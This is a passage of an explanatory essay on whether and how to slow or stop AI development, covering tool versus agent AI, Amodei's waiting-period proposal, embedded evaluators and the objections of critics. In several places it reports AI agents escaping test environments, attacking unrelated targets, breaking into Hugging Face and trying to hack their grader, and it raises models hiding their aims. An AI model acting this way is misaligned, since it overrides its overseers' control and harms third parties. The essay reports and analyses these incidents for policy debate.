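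Both proposals allow for superintelligence rather than stopping short of it. Drexler expects his services to become superintelligent collectively, and Bengio and colleagues list helping to build superintelligence safely as one of Scientist AI's main uses. Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build the agents unless others prevent it. A government that wanted to stop short of superintelligence could use either design, but it would still need something like Aguirre's cap.

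### Whether tools would stay tools

The best-known objection is that people won't be satisfied with tools. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool works out the best action and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. Customers mostly want the action carried out, just as people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, preferably without having to drive.

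Competition adds to the pressure to remove people from decisions. If a person's checks take up half the time a decision needs, faster AI can at most double the speed of the whole process. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the time, faster AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. As AI improves, the person becomes the bottleneck, and a rival who removes the person wins. The person may also stop being much help. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, a human partner's errors, sometimes just a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

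Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool, and it will do better whenever acting helps. It can pick which data to learn from, decide how long to think about a problem, look things up and run experiments.

Branwen uses the word "agent" very broadly in this part of the argument, counting a network as taking actions when it attends more to one part of an image than to another. A system could do that, or choose the next molecule to test from an approved list, without having strong autonomy in Aguirre's sense. The argument shows that some freedom to act makes AI smarter, but not that the useful kinds of freedom are the dangerous ones.

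The objection has held up well as a forecast of what companies would do. MIRI's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* points out that AI labs are trying to build agents because their users want them. MIRI adds that training models for harder tasks tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone intends it, and cites an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Agents are being built for science too. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from idea to finished paper on its own, the opposite of Bengio's similarly named design. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a machine-learning conference workshop.

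Drexler replies that the competitive pressure to cut people out of decisions is strongest where speed matters most, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. For big decisions, he argues, people have time to think, and an AI good enough to make an excellent decision can instead offer them several excellent options. His argument is stronger in fields where human review takes up little of the total time. If a doctor spends two weeks reviewing the plans for a four-year drug trial, cutting out the doctor saves about 1% of the time. A software company whose programmers spend half their day checking AI-written code has much more to gain from cutting out human review.

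It is also possible that most of an AI's intelligence will keep coming from learning to predict large, fixed collections of data, with a fairly thin layer on top that makes it an agent. Tools would then stay about as clever as agents, which would make them more useful. But they wouldn't be much easier to keep as tools, because anyone could add the layer.

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the move to agents, and Aguirre's liability rules are meant to slow it. Branwen's objection therefore defeats the hope that tool AI will win in the market because it is safer, but a legal requirement to build tools could still work if governments could enforce it on everyone. The more useful agents are, though, the more people will want to break the rule.

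### What existing AI has done

How much such a rule would cost depends on which kinds of AI produce the benefits. Three recent successes came from narrow systems.

In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer. The software only assesses mammograms, and a radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

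Google DeepMind's hurricane model is another narrow system. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people roughly an extra day to prepare. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days, but did only about as well on storms' strength (Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). The center's forecasters use the model as one of their tools and still issue the forecasts themselves.

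Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, came from Insilico Medicine's specialised drug-discovery AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, treated its first patient on 9 September. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Rentosertib is evidence that AI can produce a serious drug candidate, but its benefit to patients is not yet known.

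General frontier models have produced more surprising results. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to each of the five targets OpenAI chose. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results were partly the work of narrow AI. A protein that attaches to its target would still need much more work to become a medicine.

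*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and in several cases where its answer differed from the human solution, the human solution turned out to be wrong. Physicists had already turned each problem into a well-defined question, which is a large part of research.

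The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working with Claude. thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

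A strict tool rule would still allow the three narrow systems. It might well allow the physics calculations too, because Astra only had to answer questions, but the developer would have to ensure that nobody could easily turn the same model into an agent. Protein designers could go back to specialised models, though these would probably be less convenient. The Riemann proof is the result most likely to be lost, since it needed broad mathematical ability and a lot of independent work. Nobody has shown that a purpose-built prover could have produced it, although Drexler gives theorem-proving as an example of a possible service, and a computer can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is untrustworthy.

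None of the six results needed superintelligence. They are hand-picked successes, so we can't use them to estimate what share of AI's eventual benefits a ban would preserve. The two that most clearly help the public already, mammography and hurricane forecasting, came from narrow systems, perhaps partly because narrow systems have had longer to reach hospitals and forecasters. Aguirre quotes a guess by Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, that GPT-4-level models alone could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Today's models are far better than GPT-4, but whether his guess proves right also depends on how quickly firms put the models to use.

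### What more intelligence could speed up

More intelligence would help researchers make discoveries. They could find better drug targets, design molecules with fewer side effects, and notice patterns in data they already have. It would help less where they have to wait for something to happen. The Swedish researchers couldn't count the cancers that appeared between screenings until that time had passed, and a meteorologist can't test a hurricane model on storms that haven't formed.

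Better AI could help clinical trials produce more medicines even if it didn't make the trials shorter. Suppose that testing a drug in people takes eight years and that one candidate in ten succeeds. If better AI raised the success rate to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, although each trial would still take eight years.

A much better drug could need a shorter trial, because large effects are easier to see. As a rule of thumb, doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter, and a company can recruit 250 patients faster than 1,000. If a drug cured nearly everyone within a month, researchers would know quite soon that it worked. They would still have to wait to see whether it caused delayed harms, such as a cancer that appears five years later. A superintelligence might eventually predict these from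 a model of the human body, but regulators would want to see its predictions come true for many drugs before relying on them.

The length of today's trials makes instant cures unlikely even with superintelligence, so some of the delay that a halt would appear to cause would happen anyway. It doesn't prove that superintelligence would be useless in medicine.

### Ageing

A treatment for ageing is probably the largest benefit that society might forgo by halting AI development short of superintelligence. Ageing raises the risk of heart disease, cancer, dementia and many other diseases, so slowing it could do more good than curing any one of them. Greater intelligence might make a decisive difference because the problem is so complex. Many processes in the body seem to contribute to ageing, they affect one another, and researchers don't agree on which matter most. Decades of research haven't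 produced a treatment that clearly extends human life.

Trials would be slow for a treatment with a modest effect. If four in every thousand middle-aged volunteers die each year, a drug that halves their death rate prevents two deaths per thousand each year, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance in a small trial. Researchers would get an answer sooner from people in their eighties, who die at a much higher rate. And if a superintelligence found a way to make old people measurably younger within months, most of them would take the treatment before trials had shown whether it reduced deaths.

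Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for "immortality and the cure to all diseases", and calls this a real drawback. He thinks scientists equipped with AI should work on these problems first, since a cure would be of little use to a society that had collapsed. He also says that humanity can build superintelligence later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone will still share in the rewards. The last claim overstates his case, because if the wait is thirty years, most people now over 70 will miss out.

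Biologists might be able to find a treatment for ageing using a set of narrow AI tools like AlphaFold, which can predict the shapes of proteins but do nothing else. But predicting protein shapes was a well-defined problem with a lot of data and a clear test of success. Researchers have no agreed, quick way to measure whether a treatment for ageing works, so tools that solved an easier problem may not work on ageing.

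## Slowing AI down without stopping it

Supporters of pacing still want the cures that superintelligence might bring. They would let developers continue under inspection, with time after each new model to find out what is wrong with it. Nick Bostrom has a related idea, a brief pause once AGI exists. Dario Amodei makes the fullest case for pacing, and as the head of Anthropic he would have to slow down his own company.

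### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he used to think slowing AI was pointless because nobody who proposed it in 2023 had a good plan for the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

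He gives two reasons for wanting that time now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

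His second reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is only a forecast, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence, so people who find extinction far-fetched could still accept it.

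Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's case for pacing AI depends mostly on the belief that AI can be made safe. If that belief is false, beating an authoritarian state to superintelligence is no victory, and the benefits never arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Since nobody can yet reliably give a superintelligence the right aims, Amodei is betting that developers will learn how in the extra time that pacing provides.

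### What the law would require

The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says the law should set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

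Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In September, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and METR has since started work there.

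A speed limit would be hard to enforce without such evaluators. A customer can't tell from a new model which older models helped build it, but someone who can read the company's internal records might. The comparison with banks somewhat overstates the evaluators' authority, though, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which would largely fix this.

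### How the speed limit would work

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei sees no need to ban that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with nobody involved or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that no company should do it. He proposes to draw the line with a waiting period, in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It would work roughly like this:

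1. A company finishes training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable.
3. Meanwhile the company can test the model, and capability research can continue with older models.
4. A government agency can make the waiting period much longer.
5. When the period ends, the company can put the new model to work on its successors.

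Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei calls this "a first small step" and says the company may lengthen the delay.

A legislator would have to define when a model is "significantly" better, or a company could train a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. The legislator would also have to deal with the overlap between safety and capability research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. Anthropic's promise covers only what Anthropic does with its own model. If Anthropic sold the model to the public during the 14 days, the promise wouldn't stop a rival from using it for research, but the proposed law would.

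### What the waiting would add up to

Suppose six generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence. If all progress stopped during each waiting period, a 14-day wait per generation would delay superintelligence by 84 days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. So even on this most generous assumption, the longest wait Amodei suggests as a starting point would only just provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

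The true delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model. If a new model would make research 25% faster, then 90 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 72 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company by only 18 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait delays the company by 45 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put waiting periods into a more detailed model of AI progress, made by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Their results fall between those of the two simple cases:

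| Wait per model | Six generations, all progress stops | Six generations, each new model 25% faster | Six generations, each new model twice as fast | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 42 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 180 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 270 days | – |

The two middle columns assume that each generation takes longer to build than the wait. If generations shrank to a few weeks, companies would have to build new models with the help of models several generations old, and the wait would slow them down much more. The wait would also keep an endless series of generations, each built in half the time of the one before, from fitting inside a year, because no model could speed anything up until its wait was over. Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear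 reaction from running away. The comparison is fair, because a waiting period does little to slow ordinary progress but could prevent an intelligence explosion.

How much safety a longer wait adds, however, depends on how many people look for problems, whether they know how to find them, and what happens when they do. A company that spent 540 days making its older models more capable and learned nothing about alignment would reach the same danger a little later. But a 14-day wait could make a big difference if evaluators used it to discover that a model was hiding its aims, and the company then shelved the model. A fixed waiting period ends on schedule whatever the tests have shown, so the agency's power to extend it probably matters more than whether it is initially 60 or 90 days.

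Anthropic's other delay offers some evidence about what companies do with extra time. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This was clearly useful, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were, and securing a company's computers is different from aligning its models. It is also slightly alarming that a leading AI company had so many issues left to fix.

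Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause does not by itself slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for research without selling it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, which addresses self-improvement more directly.

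### What the industry and the White House have agreed to

The staff statement from July, "Pacing the Frontier", is more cautious than Amodei's essays, although he signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It says the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and calls for an international effort to develop them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but would like to have the option. The signatories want the government involved because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, and because competitors need a neutral party to check that everyone has slowed.

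OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation mostly concerns who should make the rules. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, one of the blueprint's three parts is a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. The main state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not limit how fast they may work. By endorsing the staff statement, OpenAI has supported developing the means to slow down, a much weaker commitment than a waiting period.

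President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Accord is about AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

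- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- a committee of independent board members who oversee all of this and make sure that problems get fixed

Amodei says the Accord called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, since an outside auditor needn't have anything like an employee's access. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

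### Too little, or too much

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is almost speechless at the 14-day wait. He compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was suggesting they slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. In his view, the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. Adding up six 14-day waits is Häggström's own calculation, and he thinks six generations may be far too many.

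Amodei could reply that slowing down does help if developers can see danger early enough to stop. Evaluators would help them see it, and an agency that could extend the wait would make stopping possible. But Anthropic's experiment has no such agency, and 14 days is very little time to understand a new model. Häggström is right that the present offer is tiny. His criticism has less force against a legal wait that a regulator could extend for as long as a model looked dangerous, because in practice that would come close to a conditional ban.

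Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. This is part of a wider debate about whether Anthropic should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. Häggström counts Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin on his side, though Buterin's plan in 2025 was to try legal liability before any pause. With OpenAI and Google also at the frontier, one company's stop might not delay superintelligence by much. The better argument for SURA is that it would raise awareness, since governments would find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its business out of fear.

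Representative Greg Casar wants legislation to go further. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he said in response to the November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under Amodei's plan, a company that waited, passed its audits and satisfied its evaluators could still build a superintelligence, but Casar would prohibit it from doing so.

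Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. When Anthropic asked in June for a way to pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called the request "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning billions while its competitors stood still. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Quartz had made a similar complaint about an earlier essay, saying Amodei seemed to want both to sell AI and to oversee how fast it advances.

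The details of the November proposal suggest that Anthropic isn't just protecting its lead, although it would certainly gain if the law froze the market while it was ahead. A company trying to write rules for its own benefit would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. A waiting period also does the most harm to whichever company has the best new model. If waiting were simply good for business, Anthropic would have had little reason to choose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to commercial pressure on Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November. This suggests that Amodei is sincere but investors limit what he can do alone, which is a good argument for a law.

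Some people think any compulsory delay is unnecessary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The best argument against delay comes from Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, even a 126-day delay would mean that cures come too late for many patients. He answers that progress will still seem fast.

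## The case against stopping

Two different groups oppose stopping AI short of superintelligence. Accelerationists expect AI to become immensely powerful and want that to happen sooner. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and expect AI to change the economy about as slowly as electricity did. If the sceptics are right, the accelerationists are wrong about how much society would lose by stopping, so a politician who opposes a ban can't simply combine their arguments.

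### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known accelerationist case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. In his view, rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth. He adds that nearly everyone shares in that growth, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates.

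Andreessen concludes that slowing AI "will cost lives", and calls the deaths AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word, but he has a point, because deaths caused by delay are harder to notice. When a regulator approves a medicine that kills a patient, the family knows whom to blame. They are less likely to blame the regulator when a patient dies of a disease because a medicine that would have saved them was approved two years late. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay too much. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, under which officials hold a technology back until somebody has shown it is safe, and says it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire.

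However, today's statistics also leave out the people a future AI might kill. Counting them requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which Andreessen doesn't do. His manifesto lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" and declares that people will always be the masters of technology. Vitalik Buterin shares most of Andreessen's enthusiasm but makes an exception for superintelligence, so one can accept nearly all of the manifesto's history and still reject its conclusion about AI.

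Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of the start-up Mechanize, argue more carefully in *The future of AI is already written* that governments can't steer technology far by prohibiting it. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, soon after it becomes possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately for over 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities with street grids. Barnett and colleagues infer that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses.

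They also have a theory of why some restrictions last. Countries can give up nuclear power because coal and gas are close substitutes, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and states kept stockpiling them despite efforts to stop it. Restrictions on human cloning can last because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that could do every job would give an advantage quickly and have no substitute, so they expect any attempt to forgo it to fail.

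But the essay allows that governments may be able to delay a technology. This concedes a good deal to supporters of a conditional ban, who want a delay. A delay could also change which technologies come first, and Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize that society can choose to change that order. In AI's case, a few years might be enough to develop better alignment methods before superintelligence. Simultaneous discovery shows that an invention doesn't depend on one genius, but not that two people would have made it if both their governments had forbidden it.

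Mechanize wants full automation soon because it expects great benefits from it. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett and colleagues accept that wages could fall below what people need to live on, but think that investments and welfare payments would leave most people far richer. They hope for medicine that reverses ageing, and want to get there "as soon as possible". Elsewhere they criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for making predictions that nobody can test before superintelligence exists, though their own hopes cannot be tested before then either.

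Mechanize and Andreessen would both lose money from a halt. Mechanize sells leading AI labs simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks such as debugging software, and it wants to enable the automation of "all valuable work in the economy". Both of these essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Andreessen's firm led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, which builds similar "training gyms" for AI agents. These interests give both a strong reason not to look for flaws in their own arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

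### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society gradually. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed most of life over decades. They don't use "normal" to mean trivial or predictable, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

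Narayanan and Kapoor think people who use the word "superintelligence" confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change the world around it. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than people who use it.

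A capable system gains power only if somebody gives it money, machines or network access, or fails to stop it from taking them. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will get power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from it, with methods engineers already use, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a program can access only what its job requires.

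They expect slow effects because, after a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-detection program from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

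If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, the uncounted victims Andreessen describes are mostly waiting for hospitals and firms to change, not for more capable models. Halting frontier development would then cause few deaths for years, because society would still have plenty of existing AI to absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions for other reasons.

### Resilience or restriction

Resilience is the capacity to take a shock and keep working. As a policy, it means building many defences that limit damage no matter who causes it. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving criminals their passwords. Training a model to refuse criminals doesn't help much, because a marketer and a thief can ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. To defend against biological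 weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and governments to track dangerous materials.

They call the alternative "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, controls on chip exports and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They expect these limits to need ever harsher enforcement, because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Limits would also leave most products relying on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. And a government that relies on a single barrier has no other protection if that barrier fails.

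*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson shares its view of the economy but not its view of the dangers. The paper gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification.

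By this test, the Sanders-Casar bill is less extraordinary than it looks. It is precautionary, but an act of Congress is the normal process. Whether it restricts the innocent depends on the danger, because the developer isn't the culprit if a terrorist misuses a model, but probably is if the model escapes and attacks someone.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction could gain only a few months, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that much. This is a strong objection to keeping existing capabilities secret, but a much weaker one to a treaty that stopped everyone at the frontier, since the followers would have nothing newer to copy. They also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to pass laws, find money and share information, and that the US federal government is bad at this.

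### How the 2025 predictions have fared

The economic predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* have held up best, though they are about decades and have been tested for only a year. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited Thompson's observations that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Their doubts about AI's abilities have held up less well. In 2025 they called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents and thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. In May, on a blog that shares the essay's title, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long,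 and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

They had also predicted that AI would leave people far behind at relatively few real-world mental tasks, as it has in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. Levent Alpöge, who guided Claude towards its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. His account is uncomfortably close to their description of chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

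Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already near the limit of what is possible at both tasks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, since the canvassers were evidently nowhere near the limit. It doesn't strictly refute the prediction itself, because they had already said that people often give to charity willingly. The forecasting prediction is harder to judge, partly because they didn't specify how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as overconfidence.

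*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts that models will probably reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at routine tasks through at least 2029. Its co-authors include forecasters from the AI Futures Project, who expect superintelligence much sooner than the others do. Models have already largely solved many of those benchmarks, and they still make up facts.

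The most important prediction for a ban is about the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to be gradual, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that a loop of self-improvement would start within 2 to 10 years and make every estimate of what AI can't do irrelevant. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is compatible with gradual change, but a much faster change than electricity ever brought.

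### Objections to the bills and to a treaty

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill the day it was announced. In a statement (ITIF, 2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argued that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, while many of the worst risks are speculative. He wants safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable AI. He also warned that China would continue even if the United States stopped, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

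The tangible benefits come from existing AI, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. The benefits of future systems are speculative too. Castro's point about China is stronger, but it counts against a ban in one country, not a treaty that China had joined.

But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban more than what most people call superintelligence. Its definition includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably qualify. The bill would also pause advanced AI development. Castro is right that such a law could sacrifice useful AI, including some that poses no threat to human survival.

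Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a more basic objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He is responding to a proposed international treaty, but most of his points would also apply to the bills. He argues that intelligence, like beauty, is a judgement rather than a quantity, and that no test separates a superintelligence from today's AI. He concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI. His main example is driverless cars, which he thinks could cut the toll of road accidents by 80–90%. But driverless cars don't need superintelligence, so they are a better argument against banning all advanced AI than against banning superintelligence.

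Kaplan also doubts that AI can keep improving itself without limit. A programmer might cut a browser's page-load time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page load before someone requests it. AI must have some limit too. But that limit offers little protection unless it is close to human ability.

Kaplan's last argument is that AI has no goals except those people give it. Writing just after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, he pointed out that the company had switched off safeguards and told the model to look for ways to attack. In his account, the model broke into another company, Hugging Face, finished its task and reported the results. Amodei's later account is less reassuring, because in it the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. But even in Kaplan's version, a system doing what its developers asked broke into a company they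 hadn't meant it to touch. An AI with no goals of its own could cause a catastrophe in the same way.

### Whether the past can reassure us

Andreessen's example of vaccines and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electric factories are good evidence about AI only if AI is the same kind of technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can take effect gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

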